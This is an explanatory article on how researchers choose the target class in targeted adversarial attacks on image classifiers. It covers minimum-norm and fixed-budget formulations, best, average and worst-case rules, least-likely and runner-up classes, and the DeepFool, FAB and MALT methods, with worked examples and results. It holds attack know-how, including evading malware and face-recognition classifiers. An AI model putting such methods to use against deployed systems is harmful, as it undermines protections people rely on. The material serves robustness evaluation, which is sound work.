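# Choosing the target of a targeted adversarial attack on a classifier

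## What is the target of an attack, and why does someone have to choose it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "benign" for a file. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong although a person would still see what it is. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and showed that deep image classifiers have the same weakness. One of their figures shows a variety of photographs, all barely changed, that the network AlexNet labels "ostrich".

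Someone chose ostrich as the label for those images. The method that produced them takes a wrong label, called the target class, as an input, and it would have run with a different one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the target class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

### Scores, regions and distances

The input x is a list of m numbers between 0 and 1 (for an image, the pixel values). A neural network turns x into a vector of raw scores, the logits, f(x) = (f₁(x), …, f_K(x)). The most common design has one score for each of the K classes. Researchers call this one-hot encoding because the training label for class k is a vector with a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that most attacks assume one-hot encoding, and it is the default here, though some networks express their answers as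 codewords or sets of labels instead.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 5, 4 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Softmax never changes the order of the logits, so the classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the largest logit (the "argmax").

All the inputs that a classifier assigns to the same class form a decision region, and the decision boundary is where the two highest scores tie. These regions are much simpler in the space of output vectors, where the region of class t contains every vector whose t-th entry is the largest, and its edges are flat. In the space of inputs, the network's many layers determine the region's shape, and no usable formula describes it.

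The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. Its L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation that is small in one norm can be large in the other. For example, changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.7. A perturbation with the same L2 norm, spread equally over only four of the numbers, would change each by 0.87, most of the way from black to white. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use both norms, along with a count of altered pixels, and concede that no such measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

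### The smallest change, or any change within a limit

Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem in a form that is still standard. Given x and a target t different from C(x),

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^m.

The first constraint requires the classifier to output the wrong answer t, and the second keeps every pixel value within the valid range. The solution is the nearest valid image that the classifier classifies as t. Szegedy and colleagues noted that there might be more than one such image, and that finding one exactly is hard in general. They therefore relaxed the problem and minimised c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), where the loss is large when the network gives t a low probability, and searched over the weight c until the network classified the result as t. This method would be exact if the loss were convex. With a neural network it is not, so the method gives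 an approximate solution, a perturbation that achieves the target and whose size is an upper bound on the true minimum.

The other common formulation fixes the maximum size of the perturbation in advance. Given a budget ε, the attacker looks for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes the classifier answer t. In practice, the attack lowers the loss for t as far as it can within that budget, then checks the label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack methods, calls the two families MinNorm and FixedBudget and gives an L∞ budget of 8/255 as a typical setting.

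Solving the minimum-size problem also solves the fixed-budget problem for every budget. Let D_t(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that takes x into class t. Then t is within reach at budget ε exactly when D_t(x) ≤ ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) uses this to plot, for each model and every ε, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Someone with only a fixed-budget attack has to run it again for each ε, or do a binary search on the budget for each input, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) suggests.

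Testing with a single budget can also be misleading. When Scionis and colleagues changed the budget ε from its usual value on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 17 defended models moved five or more places in the ranking under the L2 norm. Comparisons between targets have a similar problem. If an image of a dog lies at distance 0.4 from "cat" and 0.9 from "truck", an ideal attack with a budget of 0.5 succeeds only for "cat". With a budget of 1 it succeeds for both targets, and with 0.3 for neither. An experimenter who used either of those budgets and recorded only success or failure would conclude that the target made no difference.

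### An untargeted attack still ends up in some class

Let y be the correct class of x, and suppose that the classifier gets x right. (Papers differ on whether y means the true label or the original prediction; for inputs that the classifier gets right, the two agree.) The untargeted problem asks for the smallest δ with C(x + δ) ≠ y. But the inputs outside the region of y are just the regions of all the other classes put together, and the nearest point of a union is the nearest among the nearest points of its parts. Hence

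D(x) = min over t ≠ y of D_t(x).

Carlini and Wagner note in a footnote that an untargeted attack is a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) similarly treats both kinds of attack as targeted attacks with a set of acceptable labels. It follows that an untargeted attack can succeed within a fixed budget ε if and only if a targeted attack on at least one wrong class can.

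An attack always has a target, even when nobody names one. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) measures the progress of an untargeted attack as the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. The attack succeeds once this difference is positive. For a targeted attack, the measure is the target's score minus the highest score among all other classes. While the original class still scores highest, the two measures are equal if the target is the highest-scoring wrong class. An attacker who increases the untargeted measure is therefore running a targeted attack on whichever wrong class scores highest at that moment, and that class may change during the attack.

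In theory, an untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because it can succeed with any wrong class. Carlini and colleagues warn that in practice, a separate targeted attack on each of the K − 1 wrong classes sometimes gives better results than one untargeted run. They explain that many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, and these are not exact opposites. Separate runs may also help because a gradient search uses only the local slope, and giving it a different target each time makes it try directions it would otherwise miss. With 1,000 classes, this takes 999 runs per image. Much of the practical interest in choosing targets well comes from wanting the same benefit with fewer runs.

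### A class is a region, and the attack arrives at a point

Naming a target class leaves open which output vector the attack should produce. Suppose the logits are again (5, 4, 1) and the second class is the target. The vectors (4.5, 4.5, 1) and (5, 5, 1) lie on the boundary of the target's region, while (2, 9, 1) lies deep inside it. Any of these could serve as a target point, though the first two would have to be moved slightly past the boundary to break the tie.

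In the formulation of Szegedy and colleagues, the output point is f(x + δ) for the best δ, so nobody has to choose it separately. Someone does have to choose it when an attack first fixes a point in output space and then looks for a perturbation that reaches it. Tondi and colleagues split the problem in this way. Their inner step finds the smallest δ that moves the network's output to a given vector r. Their outer step looks for the r in the target's region that requires the smallest such δ. Solving both steps exactly gives the same minimum as the original problem.

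Tondi and colleagues point out that the natural choice of r, the point of the region nearest to the current output, may not require the smallest change to the input. In the example, that point is (4.5, 4.5, 1). Distance between outputs doesn't measure how much the input must change to produce them. Suppose that the first two logits respond to unrelated changes in the image, and that the first takes ten times as much input change as the second to shift by the same amount. Then moving to (5, 5, 1) takes 1 unit of input change and moving to (4.5, 4.5, 1) takes about 5, although the second point is closer to the current output.

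### What the attacker can see

Comparing target points this way requires considerable knowledge of the network. In the white-box setting, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. With score-only access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the resulting logits or probabilities. With label-only access, which Chen and colleagues call "decision-based", the attacker sees only the predicted class.

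The last two are forms of black-box access. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and justifies studying white-box attacks mainly as a test against the worst case. The target problem is the same at every level of access, because D_t(x) depends on the model and the input, not on what the attacker knows about them. Access affects how well the attacker can estimate D_t(x).

### Reasons for choosing

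A real-world attacker wants a particular error. Someone who writes malware needs the classifier to label it benign, and Carlini and colleagues remark that nobody may be interested in making a benign program look malicious. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer either evade a face recognition system or pass for another person. Evasion is untargeted, but impersonation has a target determined by the purpose of the fraud, however far that person's face is from the wearer's, so the attacker chooses only the target point. Between these cases are attackers who would accept any of several answers and can choose the easiest, such as an intruder who could impersonate any employee with a key to the building.

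It is unclear how many real attackers solve anything like the problem above. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

Someone who evaluates a model, by contrast, wants to find its weakest spot. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion, so the evaluator searches for failures deliberately, and any wrong answer will do. Scionis and colleagues state that a target then serves only to steer the search. If a run aimed at "truck" ends in "ship", the evaluator counts a success, but an attacker who needed "truck" has failed. The same run can thus raise one reported success rate and lower another, which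 is a good reason for authors to state which type of attack they used, as Carlini and colleagues advise.

Experimenters who compare attack methods mostly want to test them on the same task. The opening figure of Carlini and Wagner's paper shows three attacks on images from ten-class datasets. The target is always the next class in the list, so a handwritten 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. This rule gives all three attacks the same targets, regardless of which class is easiest to reach or which error would do harm. Cinà and colleagues complain that papers on new attacks routinely differ in their models, their measures of success and the amount of computation they allow, so their results cannot be compared. Different targets can cause the same problem. If one method happens to be given nearby classes and another distant ones, the difference in their success rates reflects the targets as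 well as the methods. Researchers have therefore settled on a handful of explicit rules for choosing the class.

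## Which rules do researchers use to pick a target class, and what does each measure?

Three of the rules come from Carlini and Wagner, who name them from the attacker's point of view. They attack every wrong class separately and report the easiest one to reach as the best case and the hardest as the worst case. For the average case, they attack one wrong class chosen uniformly at random. If the attack were perfect, the best case would measure the smallest of the distances D_t(x), which is the untargeted distance D(x), and the worst case would measure the largest. The average case would measure one of these distances at random, so the average over many draws would approach their mean.

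### One experiment, three results

Carlini and Wagner ran all three cases on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the success rate and the mean size of the successful perturbations for their L2 attack and for the older fast gradient sign method. That method takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss for the target. An attack counted as a success no matter how large a change it needed.

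| Attack and dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (L2), MNIST | 100%, 1.36 | 100%, 1.76 | 100%, 2.60 |
| Carlini and Wagner (L2), CIFAR-10 | 100%, 0.17 | 100%, 0.33 | 100%, 0.51 |
| Fast gradient sign (L∞), MNIST | 100%, 0.22 | 42%, 0.26 | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign (L∞), CIFAR-10 | 99%, 0.015 | 51%, 0.029 | 1%, 0.34 |

The fast gradient sign method on MNIST succeeds 100%, 42% or 0% of the time, depending only on the rule used to pick the target class. For the stronger attack, the success rate is the same under every rule, but the size of the perturbation changes. These differences between rules still matter, although the scores themselves are dated. They come from small, undefended networks from 2016, one of which reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the best networks reached 95%.

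That distance was larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The mean L2 perturbation rose from 0.32 to 0.96 to 2.22, and the success rate of fast gradient sign fell from 100% to 2% to 0%. It isn't clear which rule produced the first and last figures in each series. Carlini and Wagner write that they approximated the best and worst cases with 100 randomly sampled targets, but the table's columns are headed "Untargeted" and "Least Likely". Sampling would have made the best case look harder than it is, because a sample of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including the easiest of the 999 wrong classes, and its easiest member ranks about tenth on average.

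Carlini and Wagner point out that an image the classifier already gets wrong needs no change in the best case. Including such images therefore lowers the best-case average. They removed these images for ImageNet but apparently not for CIFAR-10, where the images would make up a fifth of the total. If they were included, removing them would raise the CIFAR-10 mean from 0.17 to about 0.21.

The means can also be misleading because they cover only successful attacks. While choosing a loss function, Carlini and Wagner tried one on MNIST that succeeded in 80% of best cases, 44% of average cases and 18% of worst cases. The mean perturbation fell from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93 across these cases, because the attempts that needed larger perturbations had failed and were left out of the mean. Someone who saw only the sizes would wrongly conclude that the hardest targets needed the smallest perturbations.

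### What nine attempts do to a success rate

Suppose an attack on a ten-class model succeeds against each of the nine wrong classes with probability 0.3, and the nine outcomes are independent. The best case counts as a success if any of the nine attempts succeeds, so its success rate is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. The average-case rate is 30%. The worst case requires all nine attempts to succeed, so its rate is 0.3⁹, or about 0.002%. Adding classes widens this range. If the attack succeeded with probability 1% per class, still independently, the best-case rate would be 63% with 100 wrong classes and over 99.9% with 999.

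An attack's success on one target class is not independent of its success on the others for the same image. If it were, the loss function with the 44% average would reach at least one of the nine targets (the best case) for 99.5% of images and all nine (the worst case) for 0.06%. Carlini and Wagner measured 80% and 18%, so the attack failed on every target for a fifth of the images.

One reason is that all nine attacks start from the same image and must overcome the same leading class. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tracked the class probabilities during their attack. Attacks that needed more change overall needed it to leave the original class, while the change needed to get from there to the target stayed about the same. They connect this with the network's confidence, which varies by original class. Weaknesses in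 the attack itself can also affect all nine targets. The loss in question uses softmax probabilities, which barely respond to small changes when the network is very confident, so the search can stall on an image whatever the target.

An average success rate of 30% is compatible with any best case from 30% to 100% and any worst case from 0% to 30%. All three rules give 30% if the attack can reach every target class for 30% of the images and none for the rest. If it can reach two or three classes for every image, the best case is 100% and the worst case is zero. The fast gradient sign results on MNIST resemble the second example, but they are also close to what we would expect if success on each target class were independent of success on the others, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

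A best-case success shows that a model is weak somewhere, but not that an attacker can cause the particular error they want. A worst-case success is a far stronger finding because it means the attack can produce every wrong answer for that image. A worst-case failure is much less informative, since one difficult class is enough to cause it. The average case suits an attacker whose goal is unrelated to what the image resembles.

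### The least-likely class

Finding the worst case takes an attack on every class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used a rule that needs only the classifier's scores on the unmodified image X:

y_LL = the class y with the smallest p(y | X).

Their reason was that ImageNet contains many near-duplicates, and an untargeted attack often ends in an uninteresting error such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely class is usually very different from the true one, so reaching it means mistaking a dog for, say, an airplane. The attack starts from X₀ = X and repeats the step

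X_{N+1} = Clip{ X_N + α · sign(∇ log p(y_LL | X_N)) }.

Each step moves every pixel by α, set to 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that makes the target more probable. Clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. With ε = 16, the attack takes 20 steps.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the least-likely attack with a "basic iterative" attack, which takes the same kind of steps away from the true class, without a target. They tested about a hundred random ImageNet photographs per setting. At ε = 16, the Inception v3 network still classified 28.4% of images correctly under the basic attack and 1.0% under the least-likely attack. At ε = 8 the figures were 26.5% and 0%. At ε = 4 they were 12.7% and 9.8%, a difference too small to be reliable with so few images.

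All of these figures measure how often the classifier lost the true label, not how often the attack reached its target. They do show that a remote target can be a good direction for an attacker who will accept any error. That advantage disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues printed the images and photographed them with a phone. At ε = 16, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 60.0% under the least-likely attack and to 49.0% under the basic attack, but stayed at about 36% under a single large step away from the true class. The researchers suggest that iterative attacks rely on finer adjustments, which the camera destroys.

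The least-likely class is a guess at the worst case. It may not be the hardest class to reach, because the gap between two classes' scores doesn't measure how much the image must change. A ranking that corrects for this can put the classes in a different order.

### A fixed shift or a random draw

The simplest rule sets the target without using the image itself. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) used it in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* to compare their Boundary Attack with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The Boundary Attack needs only the model's predicted label, and it starts from an image the model assigns to the target class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they gave each image with label ℓ the target ℓ + 1 modulo 10, the same shift as in Carlini and Wagner's opening figure. For ImageNet, they drew the targets at random and used the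 same draws for both attacks.

On CIFAR-10 and VGG-19, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack did better than the other method only when there was no target. Brendel and colleagues score an attack by the median squared L2 perturbation per input number, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack scored 5.6 millionths against 7.5 without a target, and 33 against 30 with shifted targets. On VGG-19, it scored 0.29 millionths against 0.57 without a target, and 9.9 against 5.7 with random targets. Targets also made the task much harder for both methods. The Boundary Attack's score rose about 6-fold on CIFAR-10 and 34-fold on VGG-19, which means its perturbations were about 2.4 and 5.8 times as long.

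A fixed shift is easy to reproduce, and every class serves as the target for exactly one other. But on CIFAR-10 it tests only 10 of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, and the results apply only to those pairs. Which pairs are tested depends on the order of the class list. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so with a shift of one, cat images get the target "deer", never "dog", and ship images get "truck".

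Drawing targets at random samples from all pairs of original and target class, but it adds some noise to the measured success rate. With 1,000 images and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) still uses this rule, selecting 30 ImageNet classes at random as targets. It also shows that success rates under the same rule can measure different things. On the network under attack, the target has to rank first, but on networks the attacker hasn't seen, it only has to rank in the top five, because first places were rare for every method.

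### The runner-up class

The runner-up rule picks the class with the second-highest score. This class is a guess at the best case, the easiest target for the attack. Like the least-likely rule, this rule needs only one run of the classifier. If the attack on the runner-up fails, another class may still be close.

Several recent papers use a version of the runner-up rule, which targets the most probable wrong class. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) compares two scores for selecting images in an evolutionary search. The score that rewards confusion between the two most probable classes produced 22,976 images to which a digit classifier gave a wrong label with probability above 0.9, while the other score produced 8,419. The two most probable classes can change during the search, so the target isn't fixed in advance. *Opportunistic Target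 Selection* (2026) targets a wrong class only after it has led the other wrong classes for a set number of steps. *eXIAA* (2025) uses the runner-up to choose material to inject into an image, but it aims to change the explanation of a prediction without changing the label.

These rules make sense only if some wrong classes are much easier to reach than others. *Almost for Free* (2026) reports an example from untargeted attacks that used a small image filter against an ImageNet model. When the filter could distort the images only slightly, 39.1% of the successful attacks ended in "window screen", compared with the 0.1% that an even spread would put in each class. With more distortion allowed, the most common result was "swing", at 20.1%, and none of the top five classes had been in the top five at the lower limit. Which classes are easy to reach therefore depends on the attack and how much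 distortion it is allowed, as well as on the model.

### Some pairs of classes are harder than others

Papernot and colleagues aimed each of 30,000 MNIST digits at all nine wrong classes, for a total of 270,000 attacks. Their method sets pixels to full brightness, two at a time, until the network outputs the target class or 14.5% of the pixels have changed. 97.10% of the attacks succeeded, and these changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

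The failures were not spread evenly. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into something else, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. To put a number on each pair, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of target t from source s as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε is the mean share of pixels changed at that rate. In practice they ran the attack with nine different limits on the number of changed pixels, from 0.3% to 38.3%, and added up the area under the resulting curve. If raising the limit lifts the success rate from 40% to 90% and the mean change from 1.5% to 3%, that step adds 0.5 × 2.25%, or about 1.1%, to H. They show the resulting matrix as a grid of shades, without printed values.

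The measure can understate how hard a pair is when the attack often fails on it, because the area stops at the highest success rate the attack reaches. A pair on which the attack always succeeds with 4% distortion scores 4, while a pair on which it succeeds only half the time, with 6% distortion, scores 3. The overall success rate was 97%, so this can't have affected the MNIST matrix much, but it would matter against a robust model.

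The matrix also depends on the attack used. A method that can only brighten pixels can't erase a stroke, which may be why the thin digits 1 and 7 were hard to produce. Carlini and Wagner's attack can also darken pixels, and their network labelled an all-black image as 1 without any attack. In their example grids, which use one image per digit, a 7 aimed at 6 changed most visibly.

In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) tried to predict how hard each target class is to reach by measuring distances between classes instead of running an attack. They then tested the predictions with the fast gradient sign method. Their best distance measure identified the most likely wrong classes with accuracies of 99.9% and 94.4% on two CIFAR-10 networks, but only 55.3% on MNIST, where nearly every class was exposed. They recommend listing four classes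 out of ten, but a random list of four would catch about 40% of errors if the errors were evenly spread.

More recent work still breaks results down by class. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), which tries to recover the original label of an attacked image, sorts targets by their rank in the classifier's confidence and associates low ranks with larger perturbations. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines three risks: for a single source and target, for a single target averaged over all sources, and averaged over all pairs. When classes are equally common, the last is the same as the average case. The paper also plots a success curve for each target class, which shows the variation that the average hides.

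It also proves that the spread should become unimportant as images grow. If every decision region fills at least a fixed share V₀ of image space, and no class of images is packed too densely, then forcing a chosen class requires at most (1 + √(ln(1/V₀) / πnγ))² times the untargeted allowance γ. Here γ is the mean squared change per input number and n is the number of inputs. The factor tends to 1 as n increases, but slowly for small perturbations. For a colour image of 400 by 400 pixels and 30 regions of equal size, it is about 1.3 at γ = 10⁻⁴ and about 6 at γ = 10⁻⁶, and the paper gives these two values as the typical range. The density condition is a bigger obstacle. The paper's measurements show that real image classes occupy so little of the space that the corresponding lower bound on the success probability of untargeted attacks falls below zero and so guarantees nothing.

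## Which wrong class is nearest to a given input?

The runner-up rule ranks wrong classes by their scores on the unmodified input. A better estimate of D_t(x), the distance to class t, also accounts for how fast a change to the input can raise the score of t relative to that of the predicted class. This estimate is exact for a linear classifier, and several attacks on neural networks use it as an approximation.

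### The linear case

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant, f_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i. The weight vector w_i is also the gradient of f_i, the list of rates at which the logit changes with each input number. Let y be the predicted class and i any other class, and write

g_i = f_y(x) − f_i(x), v_i = w_i − w_y.

The logit gap between class y and class i, g_i, is positive, and v_i is the gradient of class i's logit minus the gradient of class y's. A perturbation δ changes the gap to g_i − v_i·δ, so the two classes tie when v_i·δ = g_i. The points where they tie form a hyperplane, the flat boundary between the classes.

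By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, v_i·δ is at most ‖v_i‖₂ ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the direction of v_i. The perturbation must therefore have a length of at least

d_i = g_i / ‖v_i‖₂,

and δ = (g_i / ‖v_i‖₂²) v_i has exactly this length. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this formula to find the nearest wrong class, the one with the smallest d_i. In their geometric picture, the region of y is a polyhedron with x inside it, and the attacker wants the nearest face.

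In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) explain the ratio as a distance divided by a speed. The logit gap is the distance to cover, and the norm of the gradient difference is the speed at which a change to the input can cover it. Melamed and colleagues say in their slides that ranking classes by their logits alone ignores the slope, which is this norm.

For example, a classifier that takes two numbers as input might have three classes with logits A = 2, B = 0.5·x₁ + 1.5 and C = 4·x₂. At x = (0, 0), the logits are 2, 1.5 and 0, so the classifier predicts A with probability 0.57, followed by B at 0.35 and C at 0.08. The gap between A and B is 0.5 and closes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, so B is 1.0 away. The gap between A and C is 2 but closes by up to 4 per unit, so C is only 0.5 away. At the point (0, 0.5), A and C tie at 2 while B is still at 1.5.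 The runner-up rule therefore selects B, the farther wrong class, and the least-likely rule, meant as a guess at the hardest target, selects C, the easiest.

The speed v_i depends on both gradients. If every change that raises the logit of i raises the logit of y just as fast, then v_i is zero and the logit of i never catches up with the logit of y, even if its gradient is large.

For the class with the smallest d_i, d_i equals D_i(x), because every other class needs a longer perturbation to match y's score and so cannot score higher than y at that point. For the remaining classes, d_i is only a lower bound on D_i(x), because a third class may have the highest score where i and y tie. The formula also ignores the valid range of pixel values, which can make the true distance longer.

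### Other norms

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε closes the gap most by changing each number by ε, upward where its entry in v_i is positive and downward where it is negative. This reduces the gap by ε times the L1 norm of v_i, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The L∞ distance to the boundary is therefore g_i / ‖v_i‖₁.

The same holds for any norm if the denominator uses the dual norm. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L2 is its own dual. For L∞ perturbations the denominator uses the L1 norm of v_i, and for L1 perturbations it uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value among the entries of v_i. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues justify this in a footnote with Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz.

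The choice of norm can change which class is nearest. With x = (0, 0) again and logits A = 3, B = 3·x₁ + 3·x₂ and C = 5·x₁, the classifier predicts A, and B and C tie for second place.

| Class | Logit gap | Gradient difference | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | (3, 3) | 3/√18 = 0.707 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| C | 3 | (5, 0) | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Class C is nearer than class B in L2 distance but farther in L∞ distance. B's logit responds to both input numbers, and the attacker can change the second by as much as the first without increasing the L∞ distance. Changing both does increase the L2 distance, which favours C because its logit responds strongly to one number.

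Images leave much more room for such reversals. The L1 norm of a vector with m entries is between 1 and √m times its L2 norm, and the ratio is larger when the entries are closer in magnitude. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the ratio can reach about 388. It is unlikely to vary nearly that much between the gradients of a real network, but even a modest difference can reorder classes at similar distances.

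### Choosing again at every step

A neural network has no such formula. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) notes that finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, and that exact methods exist for some networks but are far too slow for large ones. An attack can still treat the network as linear near a given point x by replacing f(x + δ) with f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input number. The rows of J take the place of the weight vectors, and the resulting d_i is an estimate that can be too large or too small.

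The DeepFool attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeats this approximation until the label changes. At each step it

1. computes the gap and the gradient difference for every wrong class at the current point,
2. picks the class with the smallest ratio, and
3. moves to the point where that class would draw level with y if the network were linear.

DeepFool then enlarges the total perturbation slightly, by 2% in the original experiments, to cross the boundary. The class it moves the input toward can change from one step to the next. The method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge. On one CIFAR-10 network, though, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the length of the image vector, against 2.4% for the older method of Szegedy and colleagues, and took 1.1 seconds to compute instead of more than 50.

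Computing gradients for every class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) therefore lists the number of classes to test as one of DeepFool's settings. In *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023) remove the search over classes by using a single target chosen by the user. In their opening example, DeepFool gets a goose classified as an albatross with a change of 0.23%, while their version gets it classified as a mongoose with a change of 1.57%. The two figures aren't directly comparable as distances, because DeepFool stopped when the network gave "albatross" a probability of 49%, while the second attack continued until "mongoose" reached 95%.

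Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, chooses the class in the same way, using the dual norm for L1, L2 or L∞, but it moves differently. DeepFool moves towards the boundary nearest its current point, and nothing keeps it close to the original image. FAB finds the points on the estimated boundary nearest to the current point and to the original image, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Whenever it finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues. It also accounts for the valid pixel range when computing the boundary points, but not when choosing the class.

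Suppose that, in the first example, C's logit rises as 4·x₂ only until x₂ = 0.3 and then stays at 1.2. The logits near the starting point are unchanged, so the rule still places C at a distance of 0.5 and B at 1.0. DeepFool moves to (0, 0.5), where C's logit is flat, then switches to B and ends at (1, 0.5). The total perturbation has a length of 1.12, but moving directly to (1, 0) would have required only 1.0. Choosing the target again let the attack succeed but didn't undo the unnecessary first step. FAB would start with the same mistake, but its bias towards the original image would gradually remove the unneeded change in x₂.

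Croce and Hein tested DeepFool and FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five L2 limits for each network. The average robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly, was 56.1% under DeepFool and 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts. Both attacks use the same rule to choose a class, so FAB's advantage must come from the rest of its method.

Both attacks also benefit from d_i being a length in the units of the input. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies the gaps and the gradients by ten, so every ratio stays the same. A loss based on softmax probabilities does depend on the scale of the logits. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, a standard gradient attack with a softmax loss left robust accuracy at 90.2%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced it to 12.9%, or 2.5% with larger steps. FAB reduced it to 0.3% with the original logits.

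For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein fix the target instead of choosing it again at each step. With 1,000 classes and 150,528 input values, the full Jacobian has about 150 million entries at every step, while a fixed target needs only the gradient of f_t − f_y. They target the runner-up first and the classes with the next-highest scores in later restarts. They report that this version, run on the top ten classes, almost always found more adversarial examples than the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and almost always fewer on MNIST. Choosing the class that looks nearest at each step is therefore not reliably better than trying several fixed targets. Trying separate targets widens the search, which may explain the gain but not the opposite result on MNIST.

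### Choosing once, at the start

MALT, the method of Melamed and colleagues, combines fixed targets with the linear rule. It ranks the classes once, at the unmodified input, and then runs an ordinary targeted attack on the best few:

1. Run the classifier on x and keep the c wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. For each of them, compute the score s_i = (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖.
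3. Sort the classes by score, smallest first.
4. Attack the first a classes in this order, and stop at the first success.

Melamed and colleagues set c = 100 and a = 9. For step 4 they use APGD, a fixed-budget attack that takes 100 gradient steps per target. Each step needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so nine failed attacks take 1,800 passes. The ranking adds 100 backward passes, about 5% of the total. Attacking all 999 wrong classes of an ImageNet model would take 199,800 passes.

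MALT considers only the 100 classes with the highest logits, so it never targets a class outside them, however near it may be. This seems to matter little, since scoring all 1,000 classes gave the same robust accuracy on the one ImageNet model where Melamed and colleagues tried it. Within the top 100, MALT's ranking can differ greatly from the ranking by logits. Melamed and colleagues show two photographs for which an attack on the runner-up failed, while attacks on the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits succeeded.

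The formulas in the paper need correction. Melamed and colleagues print the numerator of the score as f_i − f_y, which makes every score negative, so the "top" classes must be those with scores closest to zero. Their lemma for linear classifiers has the same reversed sign but takes the smallest value, which would select the farthest class. The lemma also omits the constants b_i from the numerator, so in the first example above, where x = (0, 0), the numerator is zero for both B and C, which leaves them tied. Taking the smallest ratio, with the positive logit gap (including the constants) as the numerator, corrects both errors.

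The norm in the score also has no subscript, and this ambiguity could affect the results. The lemma is about L2 perturbations, but the benchmark attacks all have L∞ budgets, for which the denominator should be the L1 norm. If MALT uses the L2 norm for these attacks, it can rank two classes in the wrong order even when the classifier is linear, as the second example shows. With nine targets to try, such an error would often do no harm, but an L1 version would follow from the theory and need no extra computation.

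### How much the gradients may change

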